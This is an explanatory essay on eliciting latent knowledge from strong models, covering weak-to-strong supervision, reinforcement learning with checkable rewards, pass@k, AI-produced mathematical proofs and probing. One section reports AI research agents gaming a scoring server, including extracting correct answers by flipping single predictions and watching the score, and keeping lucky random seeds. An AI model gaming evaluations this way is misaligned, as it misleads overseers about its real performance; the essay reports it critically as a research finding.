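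Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how two of the best methods performed on other tasks. The first reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the result of human-tuned methods. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker on code. This is what one would expect from elicitation, which cannot draw on judgement the student lacks.

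The score of 0.97 also depended on information that a real supervisor would not have. The server calculated each PGR score by comparing the agents' predictions with the correct answers, and the agents could submit as often as they liked. They never saw the answers directly, but they used the scores to decide which ideas to keep. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods.

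### Why did the gain disappear on a production model?

The method that gained only half a percentage point on Claude Sonnet 4 had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on different kinds of examples, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the correct label from the weak label and the student's own preference.

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and labels answer B as better, while the student gives answer A a 90% chance of being better. The combined probability for A is:

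(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

The method would correct the label to A. If the student gave A only a 52% chance, A's combined probability would be about 32% and the label would stay B.

Wen and colleagues think something like the second case happened with Claude Sonnet 4. On the production data, the base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels.

They suspect they failed to elicit the model's preferences properly. They asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, and did not let it reason first or try other ways of scoring the answers. So the result doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. But it resembles what the pessimistic reading predicts for knowledge that is not salient, and it came from the test with the most realistic data.

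### How did the agents get high scores without eliciting anything?

Some agents took other shortcuts, such as running the code they were supposed to judge to see whether it worked. Others tried many random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, and kept the luckiest result.

In one trick, an agent extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing its prediction for a single test question, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether PGR rose or fell. Each question had only two possible answers, so the agent could tell which was right. The agents used this trick on the questions they were least sure about.

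Anthropic found and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions from a different source. A high score on new questions is therefore not enough to show that a method has elicited the student's knowledge.

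### Can a weaker model improve a stronger commercial one?

A later experiment had more success with a production model. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training.

Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best method closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety scores and perfect scores, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public datasets. This small amount of training suggests that the stronger model already had most of what it needed to behave well, although the experiment did not test this directly.

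Claude Sonnet 5 acted more as a researcher than as a weak supervisor. It did not have to judge answers that were beyond it, because benchmarks measured whether each method worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the technical report on the wider project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner stress that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determined this. They contrast such problems with eliciting latent knowledge, which has no comparable benchmark.

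In the wider project, agents improved smaller models on ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains did not carry over when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, so people had to know enough about each kind of failure to build several different tests for it.

### What did the older tests on images and chess find?

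Two experiments in the original weak-to-strong paper addressed other differences from supervising a superhuman model. One of them, an image test, avoided pretraining leakage. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to label 40,000 images, trained probes on the DINO vision models with those labels, and tested the probes on another 10,000 images.

| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
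|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Larger DINO model | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The larger model beat AlexNet's 56.6% accuracy by 7.6 percentage points and the smaller one by 4.1, but the larger model also fell further short of the accuracy it could have reached.

In the chess test, weak supervision worked less well as the gap between supervisor and student grew. Weak supervisors labelled 50,000 puzzles with what they took to be the best move. PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student became larger, the opposite of the pattern on the language tasks. Some students did worse than they had before training.

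These students trained for five passes through the data without early stopping, compared with two passes with early stopping on the language tasks. The longer training may have given them more opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correctly labeled puzzles that people find easy, then tested them on other puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about the same as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. A person who could label only easy puzzles would have seen a clear improvement and might have wrongly expected it to extend to the hard ones.

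Newer chess results depend heavily on the models. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervisor solved only 6.9% of puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 38.1% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 39.9% when trained on correct labels, so PGR was about 0.95. Most of the supervisor's labels must have been wrong, but if the wrong moves had little pattern, the student could still have learned from the correct ones.

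A supervisor from the OLMo2 family was much better, at 28.5%, but its 13-billion-parameter student reached only 38.3%, against 54.5% with correct labels, for a PGR of about 0.38. Students can therefore sometimes recover performance despite a large gap in ability, but having a more accurate supervisor doesn't guarantee that they will. This may be because the supervisors made different kinds of mistakes, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

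Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried to remove wrong labels before training. They trained a small network, called a trust function, to predict from the supervisor's activations whether each label was correct. For the Qwen3 supervisor, about 95% of the chess labels it selected were correct. The 14-billion-parameter student trained on these labels solved 44.1% of puzzles, more than when it was trained on correct labels for a random set. The OLMo2 student improved only to 41.5%.

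The result suggests that a weak model's activations can reveal when it is likely to be right. But the trust function needed correct labels to learn this, and for chess those labels came from the same collection of puzzles. The function could transfer from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, but did worse when the type of task changed. People supervising a superhuman model might check some of its easier work, but they could not be sure that a filter trained on that work would work reliably on the rest.

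### What did the experimenters know that a real supervisor would not?

In almost all these tests, the experimenters had the correct answers, and in the assistant test they had a reward model they trusted. They needed these to grade the results, but the answers also influenced the methods. The AI agents received scores based on the answers, and the trust functions were trained on them. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks to limit the effect. A developer without the answers would have to find another way to choose a method, its settings and when to stop.

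The tests also used concepts people already had. Someone could explain each task in a sentence: find the best chess move, name the object in a picture, or choose the more helpful answer. The experiments therefore show that models can sometimes apply a human concept more accurately than their supervisor.

Gender prediction came closest to eliciting superhuman knowledge, because the model may have used features of the writing that its human labellers had never noticed. But people already had words for the answer, "a man" or "a woman", as they did for everything the weak supervisors had to elicit in the other tests.

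## Where does superhuman knowledge come from?

There are at least four ways a model could learn something that no person knows: by predicting human text, by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, by searching through a huge number of possible answers, and from experiments in the world.

The source of a model's superhuman knowledge affects how easily people can elicit it. A model that learns from human text also learns which words describe which facts, so a weak supervisor's labels can match concepts the model already has. A model trained with a reward receives only a number, and it can learn to do things that nobody has ever described.

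### How could predicting text take a model beyond any one person?

Pretraining pools the work of many writers. Suppose 101 people answer the same yes-or-no questions, each person has a 60% chance of being right on each question, and their errors are independent. The majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. A model trained on all their answers learns which answer is more common. If it always gives that answer, it could be right far more often than any one of them.

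Pooling does not correct mistakes that most people share, just as collecting more weak labels does not.

Pretraining also brings together facts that no single person has read in full. A chemistry paper might report that a compound blocks a certain enzyme, and a veterinary paper might report that the same enzyme damages nerves. A model trained on both could conclude that the compound protects nerves, even if nobody had read both papers.

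Text contains some patterns that no author noticed. In the earlier test with blog posts, for example, Llama 3.1 70B was better than people at telling which post a man had written. The model could learn the difference from the posts themselves, without anyone having to explain it.

All this supports the optimistic reading. The majority answer, the compound's effect and the author's gender all have ordinary names that a supervisor can use in a label. But predicting text is unlikely to teach a model a fact that has left no trace in anything people have written.

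### How does reinforcement learning with checkable rewards work?

In this kind of training, a program replaces the human rater. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists signals the program can use, including whether an answer is correct, how many tests code passes, whether a proof is valid and what score a simulator gives. The textbook describes such training as central to reasoning models since 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1.

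A common version, called group relative policy optimization, works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, for example eight.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

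If one of eight attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.125, so the correct attempt gets +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125, before rescaling. If all eight fail, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correct attempts are especially rare when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

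The program checks only the result, so nobody has to show the model how to reach it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models' reasoning habits as arising from this training rather than being programmed in by developers. A model could therefore find a method that no person has used. Researchers disagree about whether this happens or the training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

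The source of a model's knowledge affects how people can supervise it. If training only sharpens existing abilities, even a very capable reasoning model gets its knowledge from human text, and labels in human terms may be enough to select that knowledge. If training creates new abilities, the model may have knowledge that was never in its training text.

### What does pass@k measure?

Researchers study this question by giving a model many tries at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, then for that problem:

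pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model's chance p of solving a problem in one try is 1%. With 256 tries, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If training raises p to 50%, pass@1 improves fifty-fold, while pass@256 only rises from 92% to almost 100%. The model is much more useful, but it may not be able to solve any new problems.

Training can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve. For example, a base model, which has only been pretrained, might solve each of 100 problems on 1% of tries. After further training, it might solve 60 of them half the time and never solve the other 40. Pass@1, the average success rate on a single try, would rise from 1% to 30%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, would fall from 92% to 60%.

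### What is the evidence that training only sharpens?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in a wide range of models. In mathematics, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on every benchmark with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Tests on coding and on mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results, although most of the models in those tests had already had some training as assistants.

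The researchers also followed one model through training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 steadily fell.

A base model given hundreds of tries might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are much less likely in coding, where a program has to pass every test.

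They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that it was quite likely. This is limited evidence, since the check covered only two competition problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

A comparison with distillation makes the main result more convincing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, beat its base model at every number of tries, so pass@k can detect a wider range of abilities when a model has gained it.

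The experiments provide less evidence about training on the scale that leading developers use. One coding model was trained on only 12,000 problems for 832 steps. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher when given enough attempts. They left open whether much more training would change that, and suggested that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

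### Why does the argument weaken for very rare successes?

The argument works when a base model succeeds once in a hundred tries. Suppose instead that it succeeds once in a million. It would then have about a 0.03% chance of solving the problem in 256 tries, and would need around 2.6 million tries to reach 92%. If training raises the chance per try to 50%, it seems strange to say that training sharpened an ability the model already had.

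Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing random symbols would produce the right solution given an astronomical number of tries. They base their argument on the base models' success within 128 to 1,024 tries, which a developer could feasibly run. Their evidence therefore applies mainly to problems that the base models could solve in a practical number of tries.

It is less obvious how training could reach such a rare solution. If the model makes eight attempts at a time, a one-in-a-million success appears in about one of every 125,000 groups, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Training on easier problems is one way around this.

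Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. It will solve a similar five-step problem about 3% of the time, so about one in five groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If training on five-step problems raises the success rate per step to 80%, the model will solve ten-step problems about 11% of the time. If training on ten-step problems then raises the rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the 20-step problem about 36% of the time.

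*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model. The title of *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sums up the remaining disagreement. In the 20-step example, the model only became more reliable at simple steps it already knew, yet it can now solve a problem that was out of reach. Whether to call this a new skill is partly a choice of words. Supervision depends on whether people have a description of the result, and they may have one for every step but not for the whole.

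### What is the evidence for new abilities?

Longer and more varied training gave a different result from the one Yue and colleagues reported. In *ProRL* (May 2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems covering mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Average pass@1 rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in code and 55 on the logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many tries it had.

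Reach tended to grow most where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, pass@k with many tries stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The two papers' findings may therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics but little text about artificial logic puzzles, so further training has less to add in mathematics.

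A more controlled experiment tested whether a model can learn to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (September 2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model each function separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two functions. The model learned to apply combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two functions. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

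The researchers invented the functions, so the model could not have read about their combinations during pretraining. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can create a general ability to combine skills, at least in a simple setting. But the researchers had to teach the model the individual functions first, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward can create knowledge from nothing.

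### Does a model know an answer that it rarely gives?

Even if sharpening explains most of the gains, it gives limited support to the optimistic reading, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct, without requiring the model to recognise which one.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer on 1% of tries and a particular wrong answer on 20%. The chance that at least one of 256 tries is right (pass@256) is still about 92%. But choosing the model's most common answer would give a wrong one, and so would a method that trusts the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. In reinforcement learning, the program that checks the answers identifies the right one. A human supervisor who cannot check them has no equivalent way to identify it.

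The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used has the same weakness. It would strengthen the wrong answer in this example unless the weak labels had shifted the student away from it early in training.

Yue and colleagues measured how much room for improvement remained after training a model with the program's checks. They used six different reinforcement learning algorithms. With each one, the share of problems the trained model solved in a single try (pass@1) was still more than 40 percentage points below the share the base model solved at least once in 256 tries. The base model could therefore already produce correct solutions to many problems that the trained models did not reliably solve.

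### What did AI models prove in the autumn of 2026?

Mathematics has the clearest examples of models knowing something no person knew. Although a wave may focus extremely strongly for a moment, the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says that at a typical moment it focuses much less than in the worst case. A proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction, and a conjecture by Elias Stein about waves.

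Human mathematicians proved the local smoothing conjecture in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. One of OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension on October 18, 2026. A day later, OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (Yang, 2026).

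The pretraining text contained decades of work on waves and auxiliary equations, including the proofs from 2019 and probably 2025, but it could not have contained this proof, since nobody had one. The model needed that background and also a step that its predecessors had not taken.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof on October 26 together with a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis says that any algorithm for deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Yang reports that most researchers believed the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers had relied on it. OpenAI's system produced the disproof, and a computer checked it in Lean.

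The exponential time hypothesis is an especially useful example because a model that only pooled what experts had written would have concluded that it was probably true. The disproof must have come from reasoning that went beyond predicting their opinions.

OpenAI had already published results on 372 open problems on October 6. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe two that illustrate different kinds of novelty:

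- One result shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the region in question. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but presents its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.
- The other shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Researchers had been stuck because they could not define the whole numbers within the fractions in the way the usual approach required. The model's proof avoids the need for such a definition.

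The zeta function result looks like the experiment with invented functions on a far larger scale. Human text contained the parts, and the model found a way to combine them. In the problem about fractions, human text contained a widely used approach, and the model succeeded by departing from it.

Leech and colleagues also report that only 21% of the problems had a counterexample as their answer. A program can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many cases, but a general proof needs an argument that covers all of them, so most of the October results required more than an exhaustive search for a counterexample.

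### How much of the work did search do?

Search means generating many possible answers and keeping those that pass a check. The model's weights do not have to change, so the knowledge may exist only in the search results until someone trains a model on them.

A month earlier, OpenAI had used search on a very large scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question open for about 90 years. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 copies of a model worked at once. Over about 88 hours, they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Preparing and checking the Lean version of the proof took another 17 hours.

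That is roughly 100 billion words, which would take a person more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Nobody could have supervised this search by reading it, but that wasn't necessary because a program could check the final proof.

The October 6 results needed much less. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that they took an average of about three hours of computation on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The zeta function result was an exception because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to obtain it.

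The October results are stronger evidence of skill in the weights than the September result, because a search this small cannot find a proof unless the model is already good at choosing what to try. Three hours is still a long time for a model to reason, though, and the agent may have tried and discarded many ideas.

Neither the October announcement nor The Pioneer's reporting explains how the model acquired its mathematical skill. The announcement gives the amount of computation, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the model. The Pioneer reports only that the model used in September had been in training since late August and was much better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading public model.

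Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is a likely source of superhuman knowledge. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a program can check a final answer or a formal proof. OpenAI has used this method to build reasoning models since o1. One could test this explanation directly by giving the same problems to the model from before reinforcement learning and counting its successes over many tries. OpenAI has not published such a test.

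The model attempted about 4,000 problems in October and produced results on 372, or about 9%. That is the share of problems with results, not the chance of success per try. For any problem it solved, the base model's chance per try might have been one in a hundred or far less than one in a million, and these two possibilities would support opposite sides of the dispute.

Leakage into pretraining data is another possible source of the knowledge in at least one case. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had put drafts on closely related problems into OpenAI's coding tool for months. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and received no answer. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from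 the sessions had helped improve its models. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, found no evidence that the model behind the proof had been trained on the private drafts.

The most likely explanation for these results combines three of the sources. Human text supplied the existing methods, reinforcement learning probably made the model good at choosing and combining them, and search found the combination that worked. The evidence does not show how much each contributed. The results did not depend on experiments in the world.

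### Can people understand what the models found?

The proofs also give some support to the optimistic reading, because knowledge that came partly from reward and search could still be expressed in human terms. The models wrote their results as mathematical papers, using definitions that mathematicians share, and in many cases also as Lean proofs.

People could be certain that a proof was correct before they understood why it worked. OpenAI describes the October 26 manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. For the exponential time hypothesis, these experts included two of the researchers who had proposed it.

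Lean can check only claims that someone has stated formally. Of the October 6 results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. Even in mathematics, the subject with the best automatic checks, a fluent paper by a very capable model could be wrong.

A program can't check the answers to most questions people want to ask a superhuman model. It can verify that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that a drug is worth taking or that a plan has no harmful side effects.

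### What can models learn from experiments?

Some knowledge requires measurements that nobody has made, as with the new alloy in the earlier example. A model that ran its own experiments could learn the answer before any person did.

Experiments are slow and expensive, so developers may train models in simulators instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a simulator score in its list of rewards. But a model trained this way may learn the simulator's mistakes. If a simulated bridge never rusts, training will favour designs that would be unsafe in rain, for much the same reason that training on weak labels can favour the supervisor's errors. Developers call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

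Paul Christiano, who helped propose the diamond thought experiment, argued in an interview that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right, supervisors could face superhuman knowledge well before models do much experimenting of their own.

When a model's knowledge comes from experiments, people can check it by repeating the measurements instead of relying on anyone's opinion. But this knowledge can be hard to elicit, because the model may have learned a relationship among thousands of instrument readings. A supervisor could verify the model's prediction of the alloy's strength without having a word for the relationship behind it.

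### Which kind of knowledge do weak-to-strong tests leave out?

In the weak-to-strong tests on language tasks and chess, the student models' training data probably included text by people who were better at the task than the supervisor. The experiments therefore tested whether weak labels can elicit knowledge that people had already written down.

Knowledge that a model gains from reward or search may not appear in its pretraining text. Suppose that early in 2026 a developer had asked computer scientists to label statements about which problems are hard to solve. Most of their labels would have assumed that the exponential time hypothesis was true, and the pretraining text would have supported them. A student model would therefore have reached the same wrong answer whether it imitated its supervisors or pooled all human opinion. A student that had found the disproof would have had to contradict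 both the labels and the pretraining text to answer correctly.

Rewards can also give a model knowledge that was never expressed in language. A model that runs a power grid and gets a reward for every hour without a blackout might learn to detect a rare combination of readings that comes before a failure, and to act on it in time. Nothing in this training connects that combination to the words "the grid is unsafe". If engineers later trained the model to answer questions about safety, their labels would cover the dangers they recognised. The model could match all those labels using the idea of safety it had learned from human text, and still leave the danger it had learned to detect out of its answers.

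## Is the answer stored or worked out when asked?

A model can work out an answer that wasn't stored anywhere inside it before it was asked. Its weights stay fixed while it responds, but its activations change with every word it reads or writes. A linear probe can detect only what those activations contain when the researcher records them.

Models arrive at answers in at least three ways:

- The weights hold a fact, such as who wrote a novel, and the model retrieves it.
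- The model computes the answer in one pass through its layers, as it might when adding two small numbers.
- The model needs many passes, in which it writes out reasoning, runs code or searches through candidates, and each result becomes input for the next pass.

The idea of eliciting what a model already knows applies well to a fact the model retrieves, but poorly to an answer that takes an hour of search, because before the search the model can find the answer but doesn't yet know it.

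### Why can a probe miss an answer the model could find?

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Dividing by each prime in turn reaches 83 on the 23rd try. A quicker way is to notice that 8,051 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

Suppose a model is asked for the factors of 8,051. If it has not memorised them and cannot compute them in one pass, its activations at the end of the question contain nothing about 83 or 97, so neither a better probe nor more training labels for the probe would find them. Fine-tuning on labels can teach the model that people want prime factors, but the model still has to work them out for each new number.

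Checking the answer is much easier than finding it, since 80 × 97 = 7,760 and 3 × 97 = 291, which add up to 8,051. A model that reads the full statement "8,051 = 83 × 97" might therefore represent it as true, even though it did not represent the factors when given only the question.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a similar limit in an experiment with an ant on a grid. A model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether a proposed final position was right, given a list of moves such as "move 3 units left". Each wrong position was the true end of another route, so the position alone didn't show whether it was right. The model answered "yes" every time. For routes of two or three moves, a linear probe could partly separate right positions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.70. For four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.58, not far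 above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe seems to have worked only where the model could follow some of the route in one pass.

The same researchers tracked how a judgement formed within a single pass by asking the model whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises and probing each layer. AUROC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and reached about 0.95 by layer 16. A probe still reached 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises, so some of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. The rest required the model to combine the premises with the conclusion.

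*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether a model recognises something it has learned to conceal. After training that erases knowledge from the weights, the probe's signal fell, as one would expect, to the level for things the model had never learned.

### What do models know but never state?

Some answers are in the weights although the model almost never writes them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and proceeded as follows:

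1. The model answered each question 1,000 times, with some randomness.
2. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. If the right answer was missing, the researchers added it.
3. Several methods ranked the answers. Some used only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it was to write the answer, or to reply "True" when asked if the answer was correct. Another was a linear probe on the model's activations as it read the question and answer together.
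4. Each method's score was the share of right–wrong pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking by the probability of writing each answer got three pairs correct, ranking by the probability of replying "True" got five, and ranking by the probe's score got all eight. Gemma 2 had never written "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, in 1,000 tries.

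On average, the probe scored 40% higher in relative terms than the best method based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

These results are good evidence for latent knowledge, since nobody can derive an obscure singer's record label from the question. They are less encouraging for a weak supervisor. Choosing whichever of the model's own answers the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers added correct answers that the model had not produced, which a supervisor who does not know the answer cannot do. The researchers had also trained the probe on correctly labelled answers to other questions.

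Villuri and colleagues argue that most such knowledge is not really hidden. In their logic test, the small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, half of them wrongly, while a probe reached an AUROC of 0.96. But the model's probability of "yes" relative to "no" was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. Its preference for "yes" was too strong, and correcting for that with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead over the output probabilities shrank to 0.008.

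This explanation cannot account for everything in the 2025 experiment, because Gekhman and colleagues measured the order of the answers' scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. The tasks also differ, since a model can work out whether a conclusion follows from given premises but has to recall who married whom.

### Why does reasoning help with simple facts?

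Larger models hold far more facts but still fail to recall many of them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model held a fact by giving it the article up to the missing name and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the name. They then checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions about it without the article. Two of these reversed the fact, for example by naming a club and asking which band played its first gig there.

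GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro held 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26–34%. Rare facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro held 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it held, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

The definitions account for some of this gap. A model needed to pass only one of two tests to count as holding a fact, but had to answer all four questions correctly to count as recalling it. A model with an independent 93% chance of answering each question correctly would miss at least one of the four about a quarter of the time. The results on reversed questions are harder to explain this way, because models did worse on them when they had to produce the answer but not when they could choose it from a list.

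When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they held but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they did not seem to hold. Reasoning therefore appears to have mostly helped the models retrieve facts rather than derive them from others.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how this works by turning reasoning on and off in the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test they replaced its reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The extra computation was therefore useful in itself, although very long filler made the answers worse again.

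The content of the reasoning mattered too. Listing the earlier kings of Nepal, for instance, helped the model name the tenth. When the researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning and gave them to the model with reasoning turned off, it regained most of the benefit. False facts made the answers worse. On the harder set of questions, the final answer was right 41% of the time when every recalled fact was true, and 26% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

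Even a stored fact may therefore take some computation to reach, and a probe that reads only the question may miss it.

### When does the answer appear during reasoning?

Researchers can follow an answer as it forms by probing a model before, during and after its reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work in which probes that read only the question could predict better than chance whether the model would answer trivia correctly. Success on mathematics questions was harder to predict in advance.

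Predictions of whether a model will answer correctly improve once it starts to reason. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a linear probe predicted this with an AUROC of 0.79 at the first reasoning step and 0.95 overall, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

However, a probe can predict success without detecting the answer. It could learn that a four-digit number is easier to factor than a forty-digit one without detecting any factors in the activations. Villuri and colleagues found that four simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted success better than any of their probes when both were applied before the model wrote its answer.

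Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, avoided this problem by using probes to predict which of four options the model would choose. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Their probe pooled activations from the whole text so far, because linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance. On MMLU-Redux, a test that relies mainly on recall, the probe predicted the model's choice well from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it began near chance and improved gradually.

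The probes could have missed an answer that was already there, but the researchers also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. On the science questions, these early answers predicted its final ones poorly, so it is likely that the model had not yet settled on an answer. This result is only about the model's own choice, which may be wrong.

Whether an answer is available immediately also depends on the model. On the recall questions, a probe could read the full DeepSeek-R1 model's choice early in the reasoning. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

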